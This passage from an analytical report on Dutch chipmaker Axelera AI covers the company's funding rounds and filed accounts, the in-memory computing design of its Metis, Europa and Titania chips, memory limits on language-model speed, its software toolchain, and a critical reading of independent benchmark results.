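The first three rows total roughly $115 million, or about a quarter of the $450 million. A STEP investment would add between $12 million and $36 million, and the missing figures would raise the total further. Public bodies could well have supplied more than a third of the funding. Invest-NL's €20 million and a STEP investment in that range would make up between 14% and 24% of the February round, not counting SFPIM and CDP.

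The rest of the funding is mostly private, though the line between public and private isn't sharp. PMT and PME invest the retirement savings of Dutch metal and technology workers, which are private money managed under close public supervision. Public investors may also have made private ones more willing to invest. Invest-NL says it played a crucial role in assembling the Series B consortium. But a private fund led every share sale whose lead is known, and each public commitment is far too small to account for a $250 million round.

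### What the Dutch company register adds

Dutch companies have to file annual accounts, and Liza's *Information about AXELERA AI*, a page on a company-data website, gives some figures from Axelera's. It lists the company's equity at the end of each year, but not its turnover or profit. In accounts, equity means everything a company owns minus everything it owes.

Equity rises when investors pay for new shares and falls when the company makes a loss. Anyone who knows the equity at the start and end of a year, and the money raised in between, can therefore estimate the loss:

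$$L = S - (E_1 - E_0)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $S$ is the money received for shares, and $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the equity at the start and end of the year. In 2024 Axelera raised about €63 million in its Series B, while its equity rose by €32 million, from €2.5 million to €34.5 million. The implied loss is the difference, about €31 million. The same method gives rough figures for the earlier years.

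| Year | Equity at year-end | Raised for shares | Implied loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €8.6 million | About €10 million | About €2 million |
| 2022 | €15.4 million | About €27 million | About €20 million |
| 2023 | €2.5 million | €10 million to €21 million | €23 million to €34 million |
| 2024 | €34.5 million | About €63 million | About €31 million |

The range for 2023 reflects the disagreement over whether the $50 million included the seed round. The implied losses over the four years total €75 million to €90 million. These estimates assume that investors paid in the year of the announcement and that all the money was for shares. Accounting rules can also let a company record some development spending as an asset, which makes its losses look smaller than the cash it has used.

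Losses of this size are normal for a chip company that began selling its first product only in November 2024. At the end of 2023, six months before it announced the Series B, Axelera had only €2.5 million of equity left. A company with almost no equity can still have cash from a loan, but Axelera had little equity to absorb another year of losses, and without new investment it would probably have been in serious trouble in 2024.

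Liza's staff numbers are less useful. It lists 124 full-time positions for 2024, 38 for 2023, and zero for 2021 and 2022, when Axelera already had dozens of employees. In June 2024, the company said it had more than 180 people. The register may count only those employed by the Dutch company and leave out staff at subsidiaries abroad, but that can't explain the zeros.

The most recent accounts are for 2024. Dutch law gives a private company up to twelve months after the end of its financial year to file, so the 2025 accounts could appear as late as the end of December 2026. They may include the part of the latest round that Invest-NL dates to December 2025. Most of the February money will probably not appear until the 2026 accounts, a year later.

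### From €150 million to $400 million

At the 2024 rate of loss, €34.5 million of equity would have lasted about thirteen months. Axelera was seeking more money well before that period ended. On 21 August 2025, Bloomberg's *Samsung-Backed Chipmaker Axelera AI Looks to Raise €150 Million* (2025) reported that the company was talking to existing and new investors about raising more than €150 million ($175 million at the time) and hoped to finish by the end of the year. A spokesperson confirmed that Axelera was raising funds, but the valuation was again unclear.

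Six months later Axelera announced €210 million, about 40% more than the minimum it had sought. This suggests strong investor demand if both figures count the same kind of money, but the excess could be smaller or disappear if the final sum included loans and grants and the original target did not. The delay was short, and Invest-NL's date of December 2025 suggests that at least part of the deal was completed on schedule and that the company waited until February to announce it.

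By November 2026 Axelera AI was discussing a new round of $400 million. This would be its largest so far and would bring the total raised since 2021 to about $850 million, according to Dina, who was following a Bloomberg report of 24 November.

Alongside the $400 million, Axelera wants several hundred million in public aid through the Important Projects of Common European Interest (IPCEI) scheme (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch AI Chip Startup Axelera in Talks to Raise $400 Million*). Press reports call this money EU grants, which is slightly misleading because most of it comes from national budgets. EU law normally restricts what governments may give to individual companies, because a country could use subsidies to help its own firms against those of its neighbours. IPCEI is an exception for large projects that several member states support together and that benefit Europe more widely. Axelera would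 therefore need national governments to fund the aid and the European Commission to approve it.

The rules also generally limit aid to the funding gap, the part of a project's cost that the company can't expect to earn back. If a project costs €600 million and should bring in €350 million, both in today's money, the aid can be at most €250 million. A company applying for IPCEI money therefore has to argue that the project wouldn't pay for itself, while telling private investors that the business as a whole will be very profitable. Both can be true if the aid pays for one risky chip or a new production step, but investors would want to know which part of the plan depends on subsidy.

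IO+ reported on 25 November that the private talks might not lead to a deal and that the IPCEI process was also unfinished. Axelera attributed investors' interest to its commercial growth but gave no timetable. The $400 million is a target until investors sign. The company raised more than the reported figure in August 2025, which is mildly encouraging, but this target is more than twice as large.

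Del Maffeo wants to list Axelera AI in North America and thinks this could happen in three to five years. IO+'s *Axelera AI targets IPO within three to five years* (2026) reported the plan in October, drawing on an interview he gave to the Japanese publication Gesher Times. He did not name an exchange or a date. Counting from the interview, his range would put a listing between 2029 and 2031.

A listing would let the early investors sell their shares to the public. Venture funds usually have to return money to their own backers after about ten years, so Innovation Industries and the other early investors have a reason to want a listing around then. Until then, Axelera has to fund itself through sales, grants and private investment. If it keeps spending more than it earns, it may raise another private round before a listing.

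## Technical documents: how the Metis, Europa and Titania chips work

All three of Axelera's chips use digital in-memory computing (D-IMC) to reduce data movement. Axelera's engineers have described the design in a conference paper, slides and articles, and the company publishes specifications for each chip. Outsiders can use this material to calculate upper limits on performance. For language models, the speed of the external memory sets the limit, which is far below what the advertised TOPS would allow.

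### Why moving a weight costs energy

An ordinary computer keeps its memory separate from its arithmetic circuits. To multiply an input by a weight, it fetches the weight over wires, multiplies the two and stores the result. Sending a bit means charging or discharging a wire, which takes more energy when the wire is longer. Khan, de Lima and colleagues (2024) report in *The Landscape of Compute-near-memory and Compute-in-memory* that moving data between memory chips and processors takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much energy as the operation itself.

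That range overstates what Axelera can save, because it applies to traffic between separate chips, and most AI processors already keep the weights they are about to reuse in small on-chip memories. D-IMC removes most of the remaining data movement, from on-chip memory to the multiplier. The distance is tiny, but a chip that performs 200 trillion operations a second would otherwise move data across it very often.

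Khan and colleagues might not call Axelera's design in-memory computing. They distinguish computing in memory, where the memory cells themselves do the arithmetic, from computing near memory, where extra logic circuits do it close by. Axelera mixes memory cells and ordinary logic so tightly that its design falls somewhere between the two. Energy use depends more on the length of the wires than on which category the design fits.

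### One multiplication, step by step

Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying a matrix (a grid of weights) by a vector (a list of inputs). Eleftheriou, in *The Metis AI Platform A technical Deepdive*, puts the share at 70% to 90% of all operations. Suppose an inspection camera's model looks at two neighbouring pixels, with brightness 7 and 5, and has four weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\4&-4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}7\\5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\times7+3\times5\\4\times7-4\times5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}29\\8\end{pmatrix}$$

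The bottom row compares the two pixels, and its result would be zero if they were equally bright. The 8 means that the brightness changes between them, perhaps at the edge of a scratch. A D-IMC circuit gets there as follows:

1. The chip writes the four weights into static random-access memory (SRAM), a fast kind of memory that uses several transistors for each bit. The multipliers sit among the memory cells.
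2. It sends the 7 to both weights in the left column (2 and 4) and the 5 to both weights in the right column (3 and −4).
3. The multipliers work in parallel and produce 14, 15, 28 and −20.
4. Adders sum each row, which gives 29 and 8.
5. Other circuits apply the model's next operation, such as replacing negative results with zero, and round the results to 8 bits for the next layer.
6. The next two pixels arrive. The weights are still in place, so the chip moves only inputs and results.

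The grid on Metis has 512 inputs and 512 outputs and holds 262,144 weights (Verhoef, 2024, *How Axelera AI Uses Digital Compute-in-Memory*). A multiplication takes the same time however much of the grid it fills. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs fills only one sixty-fourth of it, so the core runs at under 2% of its peak speed unless the software uses the rest of the grid at the same time. The chip switches off idle parts of the grid, which saves energy but doesn't recover the lost speed.

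The circuit stores four sets of weights for each grid. It can compute with one set while loading the others, which TechInsights notes hides the delay of fetching them. This hides the delay only if computing takes at least as long as loading, which is usually the case for images but usually not for text.

Metis rounds weights and inputs to 8 bits but keeps the sums exact. The product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384, and Verhoef gives a maximum of about 16,000 products in one sum. The total stays below about 270 million, which fits in a 32-bit whole number, whose limit is 2.1 billion. Any loss of accuracy comes from rounding the weights and inputs before the multiplication, called quantization, or from rounding the results afterwards.

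### The analog alternative

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and applies each input as a voltage. The current through a cell equals voltage times conductance, so it represents the input multiplied by the weight. Currents that meet on a shared wire add together, so the chip doesn't need multipliers and adders for these calculations. Converters at the edge of the grid of cells then turn the total into a digital number.

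Analog computing can use very little energy. *Open-Source Heterogeneous SoCs for AI* (Conti, Garofalo and colleagues, 2024) reports up to about 600 TOPS per watt for Diana, a research chip that combines analog and digital circuits, and 15 for Metis. Diana's analog part uses much coarser weights, which gives it an advantage in this comparison, but analog designs do have a higher maximum efficiency.

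Analog computation is noisy, so an analog version of the example might give 28 the first time and 30 the next. In a network with dozens of layers, such errors can build up. Some memory cells also change with age. Khan and colleagues describe this in phase-change memory, which stores data in a material that switches between a crystalline and a disordered state. The material's resistance drifts over time, so a weight of 4 could slowly become 3.8.

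Eleftheriou had worked on analog computing at IBM, where the Hermes core used phase-change memory, so he knew the analog approach when he chose digital circuits for Axelera. A digital circuit gives the same exact result every time, and TechInsights adds that digital logic is easier to manufacture and to move to newer processes. The drawbacks are that maximum efficiency is lower and SRAM takes up a lot of space, which limits how many weights fit on the chip.

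### Metis

Metis is the best documented of the three chips. Axelera's engineers presented it in February 2024 at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference, a leading meeting for chip designers. *Metis AIPU* (Hager, Moons and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip with four AI cores that takes INT8 weights and inputs. Each core peaks at 52.4 TOPS, for a total of 209.6.

The peak follows from the size of the grid. One pass through a full grid takes 262,144 multiplications and about as many additions, or 524,288 operations. A core that does this 100 million times a second reaches 52.4 TOPS. Eleftheriou gives a negligibly different 53.5 TOPS per core, about 2% higher, which leads to the advertised 214 TOPS for the chip.

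Each core also has circuits for work that doesn't suit the grid, such as shrinking an image or applying a function to every result, so one core can run a whole model by itself. The four cores can share a model or run different ones. A safety system, for example, could use one core to find people and another to check whether they are wearing helmets. A separate control processor starts the chip, communicates with devices outside it and coordinates the cores. It uses RISC-V, a free and open standard for a processor's basic instructions.

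According to Eleftheriou, each core has 5 MiB (about 5 million bytes) of memory, including the 1 MiB inside the grid, and the four cores share another 32 MiB. The total of 52 MiB is enough for many vision models. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has about 25 million weights, which take up 25 MB in INT8. Metis can keep all of them on the chip and fetch only new images from external memory.

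In their title, Hager and colleagues give 15 TOPS per watt as the efficiency of the whole chip, whereas Eleftheriou gives it as the efficiency of the matrix engine, the part with the grids. At that efficiency, Metis would use 14 watts at its peak of 209.6 TOPS. But Axelera AI's *AI Acceleration Hardware* lists a typical power of 3.5 to 9 watts, so Metis usually runs well below its peak.

The conference paper is good evidence that Metis works, because expert reviewers select the papers and normally expect measurements from manufactured chips. But the engineers who designed Metis also chose the test conditions, and a peak figure can come from a single good chip running one favourable calculation. Investors would also want to know how many chips on each wafer work and what each chip costs to make, which papers of this kind rarely cover.

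### Europa

Europa is a larger version of the same design with more functions around it. Peddie (2026), in *Axelera brings Europa into enterprise inference*, reports that it has been shipping since 15 September. The specifications below come mainly from Axelera's product pages.

| | Metis | Europa | Titania |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cores | 4 | 8 | 64, on two chiplets |
| Peak speed | 214 TOPS (INT8) | 629 TOPS (INT8) | 2,500 trillion operations a second (FP8) |
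| Number formats | INT8 | INT4, INT8, INT16 | Adds floating point (FP8 and FP4) |
| Shared on-chip memory | 32 MiB | 128 MB | Not published |
| External memory | Up to 16 GB | Up to 64 GB | 128 GB |
| External memory speed | Not published | 200 GB/s | 2,458 GB/s |
| Power | 3.5–9 W typical | 45 W maximum, 30–40 W typical | 400 W maximum |
| Status | On sale | Shipping | Planned for 2028 |

Europa's peak is three times the 209.6 TOPS of Metis. It has twice as many cores, and each core is 1.5 times as fast, probably because of a faster clock.

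On paper, Europa is no more efficient than Metis. The 45 watts given in Axelera AI's *Europa AIPU* is the chip's thermal design power, the heat its cooling must be able to remove. Dividing 629 TOPS by 45 watts gives 14 TOPS per watt, slightly below the 15 for Metis, even though Europa uses Samsung's 5-nanometre process and Metis an older 12-nanometre one. On these figures, Europa improves on Metis mainly in size and functions.

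The comparison puts Europa at a slight disadvantage, because its 45-watt figure covers the whole chip, while the 15 TOPS per watt for Metis may cover only the matrix engine. The D-IMC circuits may well have become more efficient, but Axelera has not published a separate figure for them.

Some of Europa's power goes to 16 RISC-V vector cores, small processors that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. According to Axelera AI's *Axelera launches Europa AIPU*, they reach about 4.9 trillion operations a second, under 1% of the chip's total, and do work that isn't part of the AI model. A camera's video needs decoding, resizing and colour conversion before a model can use it, and the model's raw output needs sorting into a list of objects. With Metis, the computer's main processor does all this. Europa uses its vector cores and a video decoder instead.

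xpu.pub's *Axelera’s Europa NPU Hits 629 TOPS in 45 W* makes the point that these additions reduce TOPS per watt but should save energy in the system as a whole. Both chips still need a host computer, usually with an Intel-type processor, which can easily draw more than 45 watts by itself. A factory that buys a Europa card pays for the electricity of the whole machine, so TOPS per watt of the card is a poor guide to its bill.

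Axelera also advertises Europa as having two to three times the performance per watt of its competition. The company bases this comparison on its own tests and competitors' published figures, and doesn't name the competing products in its charts.

### The memory limit on language models

Language models suit this design less well than vision models because they use each weight much less often. A vision model applies the same weights at each position in the picture. For a layer that covers an 80 by 80 grid, a Metis core uses one set of weights 6,400 times, which takes 64 microseconds. Loading the next 262,144 weights in that time requires about 4 GB/s, a modest speed for external memory.

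A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and uses every weight once for each token. The grid finishes with a set of weights in a hundredth of a microsecond, so the memory would have to deliver 26,000 GB/s to keep one core busy. Europa's external memory delivers 200 GB/s for all eight cores.

The weights of a large model can't stay on the chip either. A model with 8 billion weights takes 8 GB in INT8, over 60 times Europa's 128 MB of shared memory. The chip has to read all 8 GB from external memory for every token, which sets a limit:

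$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory speed}}{\text{weights}\times\text{bytes per weight}}=\frac{200\text{ GB/s}}{8\text{ billion}\times 1\text{ byte}}=25$$

At 25 tokens a second, the model needs about 0.4 TOPS, less than a thousandth of what Europa advertises. Doubling the number of cores would make no difference to this user. This is fast enough for a chatbot, since few people read that fast. But an AI agent that first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take almost seven minutes to start its answer.

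INT4 uses half as many bytes per weight as INT8, which raises the limit to 50 tokens a second but makes rounding coarser. Europa supports INT4, while Metis multiplies only in INT8.

Serving several users at once helps more. The chip can read a weight once and use it for the next token of every conversation. It also has to read each conversation's cache, the intermediate results that the model stores for earlier tokens so that it needn't recalculate them. The limit on the total for all users is:

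$$T \le \frac{U \times B}{W + U \times K}$$

Here $U$ is the number of users, $B$ the memory speed, $W$ the size of the weights and $K$ the size of one user's cache. In a typical 8-billion-weight model, the cache for a conversation of 4,096 tokens takes roughly 0.3 GB in 8-bit form. With 16 users, Europa would read 12.8 GB for each round of tokens. This limits it to 250 tokens a second in total, or about 16 for each user. The total is ten times the limit for a single user.

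This explains how Axelera can list up to 4,205 tokens a second for Qwen3 8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, on a card with four Europa chips. Together the chips read 800 GB/s, enough to go through the weights 100 times a second in INT8. Each pass through the weights must therefore have produced at least 42 tokens, or at least 21 if the weights were in INT4.

If conversations were 4,096 tokens long, the caches would limit the card to about 2,700 tokens a second, even with unlimited users. Axelera must have used shorter conversations or a more compact cache, or counted the tokens in users' questions, which a chip can process many at a time. The figure could help a company planning a service for 40 employees if the company knew which of these Axelera had done, but it is of little use to one person with a long document.

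### Titania

On 12 November 2026, Axelera published the design of Titania, the data-centre chip that its EuroHPC grant supports. TechPowerUp's *Axelera AI Unveils Titania Architecture* reproduces the press release. Each package contains two chiplets with a total of 64 cores, which are smaller than Europa's. Axelera plans to deliver Titania in 2028, the same target that insideHPC's *Axelera AI Wins EuroHPC Grant of up to €61.6M* (2025) reported, but Burke's *Axelera Titania Brings Native FP8 and FP4 to In-Memory Compute* gives 2027.

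Axelera appears to have designed Titania to ease the memory limit. Its peak computing speed is about four times Europa's, but its external memory is 12 times as fast. For the same 8-billion-weight model with one byte per weight, the limit for one user would rise from 25 tokens a second on Europa to about 307 on Titania.

Titania's peak of 2,500 trillion operations a second at 400 watts comes to about 6 trillion per watt, less than half of Europa's 14 trillion. This is probably partly because Titania multiplies floating-point numbers, which need more complicated circuits than whole numbers do. The lower efficiency may be a sensible trade-off for language models, since they couldn't use most of Europa's arithmetic capacity anyway.

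Floating-point formats such as FP8 have small steps between values near zero and larger steps further out. This helps because language models often produce a few values far larger than the rest. If the largest is 100, an INT8 step has to be about 0.8 to cover the range, and a value of 0.3 rounds to zero. FP8 can store it as 0.3125. Many developers release models in FP8, so Titania could run those without converting them to whole numbers.

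Axelera chose LPDDR6, a descendant of the memory in phones and laptops, over the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that leading data-centre chips use. HBM, which consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor, is faster but expensive and in short supply. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, already reads 3,350 GB/s, more than Titania will in 2028. But the H100 has only 80 GB of memory, and because it can draw 700 watts, Titania would read about a quarter more data per watt.

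Titania's large, fairly slow memory suits mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. Axelera's planned server has eight packages with a total of 1 TB of memory, and the company says it can hold a model with 1.6 trillion weights. Those weights take up 800 GB in FP4, which uses half a byte for each. If the model used every weight for every token, the server's memory bandwidth of 19,600 GB/s would limit it to about 25 tokens a second for one user. If it used 50 billion weights per token, the limit would be nearly 800 tokens a second. The real speed would be lower, because the eight packages have to exchange results as they work through the layers.

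The server would typically draw 5 to 6 kilowatts and need only air cooling. That matters to companies whose machine rooms can't support the largest Nvidia systems, whose liquid-cooled racks each draw more than 100 kilowatts.

None of these figures was measured on Titania. "We don't ask anyone to trust a simulator," Eleftheriou said in the release, noting that Europa already generates tokens at 88% of the rate its memory speed allows. For the 8-billion-weight model, that would mean 22 tokens a second out of a possible 25, which is very good. But Titania has a different type of memory, different cores and links between packages, and any of these could lower the percentage. Axelera also expects Titania to deliver up to seven times the throughput per watt of the best current data-centre servers, though it will have to compete with the servers of 2028.

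### From a PyTorch model to the chip

Customers can't use a fast chip without software to run their models on it. Khan and colleagues write that the lack of software is probably the main obstacle to in-memory computing, and quote Meta engineers who reached the same view after investigating the technology for their own work. To address this, Axelera offers the Voyager SDK, a set of programs for converting and running models.

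Suppose a manufacturer has trained its scratch detector in PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks. The developer exports the model, often to ONNX, a common file format that describes a model as a chain of operations. Voyager then quantizes the model by running a few hundred typical pictures through it, recording how large the numbers get at each point, and choosing the INT8 steps to fit. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model.

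Quantization reduces accuracy more in some models than in others. In Axelera AI's *Voyager SDK release notes v1.9.0*, the accuracy of MobileNetV4, a small image classifier, falls from 73.74% to 72.23%. The model keeps 98% of its original accuracy, slightly less than the 99% that Del Maffeo claimed for Metis when he spoke to Nenni. With the previous version of the software, the same model lost more than twice as much accuracy, so the accuracy of an Axelera chip depends partly on software updates.

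Next, a compiler turns the model into instructions for the chip. Axelera AI's *AI SOFTWARE* shows that Voyager's compiler uses TVM, an open-source project. Conti and colleagues, who worked on similar research chips, explain that the main difficulty is that the compiler has to cut each layer into tiles that fit into the small memories beside the arithmetic circuits. It then has to schedule the work so that the chip loads the next tile and stores the previous one while it computes the current one. TVM assumes a simpler arrangement of memory, so Conti and colleagues wrote their own tools.

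The compiler needs a method for every kind of operation in the model. Axelera AI's *ONNX Operator Support* lists which operations run on Metis, which run only with certain settings, and which don't run on it at all. The host computer can run an unsupported operation at the beginning or end of a model. If the operation comes in the middle, the compiler can't assign it to either the chip or the host, and the whole model may fail to run even if the chip could handle the other 99% of the work. Researchers keep inventing new operations, so a chip company without a general solution has to add them one at a time while its customers wait.

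AxScript and AxGraph, which Axelera introduced in 2026, are meant to shorten the wait. AxScript is a Python-based language that controls the parts of an AI core directly. Developers can use it to write missing operations without asking Axelera. AxGraph is a new compiler that accepts PyTorch models, including language models, and can use operations written in AxScript. The older compiler, now called AxRelay, is still recommended for the vision models it supports.

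| Route | What the developer supplies | Status in version 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| AxRelay | An exported model, usually for vision | Ready for production |
| AxGraph | An exported PyTorch model, including language models | Experimental |
| AxScript | Code for a whole model or a single operation | Alpha |

Axelera AI uses "experimental" for a feature it may change or remove without notice, and "alpha" for one that is usable but incomplete. Its *Voyager SDK* still labels language-model inference experimental, although the release notes list the models themselves as beta. The models run only on Linux and handle at most 4,096 tokens, about 3,000 English words, which is too few for many reports and contracts.

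*Axelera opens its AI processor architecture* (Peddie, 2026) reports the company's claim that one engineer using AI coding tools adapted the Qwen3.5 model in a day, instead of the several weeks the old process would have taken. If customers can do the same, the number of models on Axelera's official list will matter much less. But an Axelera engineer knows the chip far better than a customer does, and getting a model to run is easier than getting it to run fast.

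Axelera also promises that models that run on Europa will run on Titania without adaptation. That is plausible for models that go through a compiler, since Axelera can update it. AxScript code may be harder to move, because it describes how data flows through a particular kind of core, and Titania's cores are smaller and use different number formats. The code might run on Titania unchanged but need rewriting to perform well.

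Axelera released version 1.9 of Voyager on 8 October 2026, about three weeks after Europa began shipping. According to the release notes, this version does not yet support Europa, although Axelera's product pages offer one SDK for both Metis and Europa. The first Europa customers presumably received a separate version directly from the company.

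## Test results: measured speed, power use and model support

At least two independent testers have published measurements of Metis. Their results suggest that a whole chip can classify about 2,000 small pictures a second on a standard image model, using roughly 8% of its advertised arithmetic speed.

### Twelve vision models on seven devices

The larger test comes from Covision Lab, a computer-vision laboratory in Bressanone, Italy. In *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0*, Baltieri and Peruzzi (2026) ran twelve image models on six AI accelerators and, for reference, on an Nvidia RTX A5000 workstation graphics card. The accelerators were Metis, the Hailo-8 from Israel's Hailo, the Sakura II from Japan's EdgeCortix and three Qualcomm processors.

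All twelve models take a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Ten are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. ViT-Tiny is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and compares each patch with all the others. Tiny-ViT combines the two approaches. The table gives pictures processed per second, with a dash where a model did not run.

| Model | Metis | Hailo-8 | Sakura II | QCS6490 | QCS8550 | IQ-9075 | A5000 |
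|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1,131 | 2,509 | 894 | 344 | 954 | 2,122 | 6,800 |
| ResNet-34 | 580 | 1,139 | 630 | 261 | 795 | 1,365 | 3,738 |
| ResNet-50 | 516 | 771 | 507 | 238 | 690 | 1,148 | 2,844 |
| ResNet-101 | 330 | 112 | 355 | 174 | 557 | 714 | 1,554 |
| ResNeXt-101 | – | 61 | 71 | 87 | 270 | 296 | 1,236 |
| MNASNet-0.75 | 1,156 | 3,081 | 956 | 398 | 928 | 3,377 | 4,481 |
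| MobileNetV3-Small | – | – | 1,162 | 446 | – | 3,523 | 3,393 |
| MobileNetV4-Small | 1,581 | 5,948 | 1,262 | 444 | 951 | 4,092 | 5,299 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | – | – | – | 305 | 720 | 1,503 | 1,898 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | – | – | – | 150 | 450 | 645 | 1,218 |
| ViT-Tiny | – | 94 | – | 217 | 420 | 666 | 2,317 |
| Tiny-ViT | – | – | – | 133 | 257 | 334 | 1,515 |

Metis ran six of the twelve models, fewer than any other device. Baltieri and Peruzzi's summary lists the same limits for Metis and Hailo-8, but Hailo-8 also ran ResNeXt-101 and ViT-Tiny.

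On ResNet-50, the A5000 was 5.5 times as fast as Metis. It returned a single result in 0.40 milliseconds, compared with 2.9 for Metis. Both are fast enough for a camera that takes a picture every 33 milliseconds. The A5000 ran even faster, at 3,631 pictures a second, when Covision used Nvidia's own quantization tool.

Baltieri and Peruzzi published the accuracy of the quantized models only for the A5000, so a buyer can't learn from their study how accurate the models were on Metis at these speeds.

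### One core or a whole chip

ResNet-50 needs about 8.2 billion operations per picture, so 516 pictures a second comes to 4.2 trillion operations a second. Measured against the whole chip, that is a very small share of the peak:

$$\frac{516\times 8.2\text{ billion}}{214\text{ trillion}}\approx 2\%$$

This is probably too low by a factor of four, because the 516 seems to come from one of the chip's four cores. Baltieri and Peruzzi also tested Metis in a "4×" setup, which reached 2,211 pictures a second on ResNet-50. They describe this setup as a card with four chips in one place and as four cores in another.

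Other measurements suggest that Covision's 2,211 pictures a second came from four cores. Axelera AI's *Model Zoo*, the company's list of ready-made models, gives 1,825 for a card with one chip. Bergeron (2026), in *Measuring the Power Efficiency of Axelera Metis*, got about 2,050 from one chip, and a quarter of that is 513, close to Covision's 516. Covision may instead have used one core on each chip of a four-chip card. In either case, 516 is the speed of one core, which reached about 8% of its 53.5 TOPS peak. The A5000 would then be only 1.3 times as fast as a whole Metis on this model.

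ResNet-34 ran 4.60 times as fast in the 4× setup as with one unit, and ResNet-50 ran 4.28 times as fast. Four identical units shouldn't do more than four times the work of one, so something else must have changed between the runs, perhaps the compiler settings or the time spent waiting for the host computer. Baltieri and Peruzzi attribute the variation to how well the work divides, which can explain a factor below four but not one above it.

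The Hailo-8 figures look less plausible. Baltieri and Peruzzi report that Hailo-8's speed on ResNet-50 rose from 771 to 4,625 images a second with six streams at once, about twice the speed of a whole Metis. That would take 38 trillion operations a second, but Hailo-8's advertised peak is 26 trillion. ResNet-18, at a reported 15,053 images a second, would need about 54 trillion.

On five of the models, the six-stream speed is almost exactly six times the one-stream speed, which is rare in real measurements. Perhaps the one-stream figure was already the chip's total and someone multiplied it by six. If so, a whole Metis beat Hailo-8 on all six models that Metis could run, which would support the claim of "Higher FPS [frames per second] than Hailo" in Axelera AI's slides for the European Space Agency.

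### Why most of the chip sits idle

Using 8% of the peak isn't unusual. On ResNet-50, the A5000 did 23 trillion operations a second, roughly a tenth of the 222 trillion on its data sheet, though the data sheet figure is for 16-bit numbers.

One cause is that small layers leave most of a core's grid empty. ResNet-50's first layer has 147 inputs and 64 outputs, which fill less than 4% of the grid. Unless the software fills the rest, the core takes about 125 microseconds to apply this layer at 12,544 positions in the image, although the layer accounts for only 3% of the model's arithmetic. With a full grid throughout, the core could finish the entire model in 156 microseconds.

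Larger models make better use of the chip. In Covision's test, one core reached about 1% of its peak performance on the small MobileNetV4, 8% on ResNet-50 and 10% on ResNet-101.

The other cause is waiting for pictures, because the host computer has to decode, resize and copy each one before Metis can start on it. Bergeron, who bought a Metis module for the test, varied the number of cores, the number of sources and the part of the computer that prepared the pictures. The results are again in ResNet-50 pictures per second.

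| Cores in use | One source | Four sources, prepared by main processor | Four sources, prepared with help from graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370 | 398 | 355 |
| 2 | 368 | 710 | 688 |
| 3 | 365 | 975 | 1,382 |
| 4 | 367 | 974 | 2,054 |

With one source, the extra cores had no work to do, and they increased the delay for each result from 12 milliseconds with one core to 41 with four. These delays fit a queue better than the extra data movement Bergeron suspected. At 370 pictures a second, they mean about four pictures were in progress for each core, so each added core lengthened the queue. In version 1.9 of Voyager, Axelera AI cut one set of queues from four pictures to one, which may reduce the delay.

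With four sources and four cores, also using the graphics processor doubled the speed of the same Metis chip. Bergeron's result was also 17% better than the figure Axelera published for this module at the time, probably because the host computer was newer. A small industrial computer with a weak processor could easily fall short of the published figure.

### Power

Covision took its power figures of 8 to 15 watts for Metis and 230 watts for the A5000 from data sheets and did not measure power itself. Its conclusion that Metis and Hailo-8 offer the best performance per watt therefore depends partly on the makers' own numbers.

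Bergeron measured the Metis module's power use with a sensor in its supply line. Metis drew 7.6 watts at 2,050 pictures a second, or about 270 pictures a second per watt. That is 2.2 TOPS per watt, compared with the advertised 15. Dividing Covision's speed for the A5000 graphics card by the card's full power of 230 watts gives 12 pictures a second per watt, about 1/22 of the Metis figure. The true gap is probably smaller, because a graphics card that processes one picture at a time rarely draws its full power. Neither figure includes the host computer's power use.

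The module also drew 3.1 watts when idle, about six times as much as Hailo-8. With a single camera sending 30 pictures a second, ResNet-50 keeps Metis busy about 1.5% of the time, so the average draw is about 3.2 watts and the efficiency falls from 270 pictures a second per watt to 9. A buyer who wants the higher figure has to connect dozens of cameras to each chip. Axelera AI's *Voyager SDK release notes v1.6* describe a feature that slows a core after a second without work and saves about 0.6 watts across the chip, but a core that receives 30 pictures a second is never idle that long.

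Axelera AI claims in the presenter notes to its slides that a module of this kind can run real-time inference at under 3 watts. That looks doubtful, because Bergeron's module used 2.9 watts when idle, even with its fan disconnected. The 5 watts on the slide itself is more believable, because customers can limit the newer M.2 Max module to around 4 watts at a lower speed.

How much a power limit slows the chip depends on the model. Axelera AI's *Model Zoo* compares a full-size card with a small module limited to 8.5 watts. The two are equally fast on ResNet-50. On YOLOv8l, an object-detection model that needs much more computation, the card processes 174 images a second and the module 96. The module's host computer was also weaker, but the power limit is the more likely cause of the gap, since demanding models keep more of the chip's circuits busy and so use more power.

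HotHardware's *AI Start-Up Axelera Dominates Machine Vision Benchmarks With Efficient, Fast Accelerators* describes a further test, with 14 high-definition video streams and seven object-detection models. Axelera's products used the least energy per picture on every model, ahead of devices from Nvidia and Hailo. The set-up is closer to a real surveillance system than Covision's. But Axelera commissioned and paid for the study, and a company that pays for a test can usually influence the choice of models and rivals. HotHardware adds that Axelera's devices tended to detect more objects, which is an advantage only if the detections were correct.

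### Axelera's own speed figures

Axelera has published several speeds for ResNet-50 on Metis, and the highest is 75% above the lowest.

| Source | Pictures per second | Share of 214 TOPS | Pictures per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelera's product page | 3,200 | 12% | 614 |
| Axelera's 2024 slides | 3,155 | 12% | 394 |
| *Model Zoo*, small module | 1,849 | 7% | – |
| *Model Zoo*, full-size card | 1,825 | 7% | – |
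| Bergeron, small module | 2,050 | 8% | 270 |
| Baltieri and Peruzzi, 4× setup | 2,211 | 8% | – |

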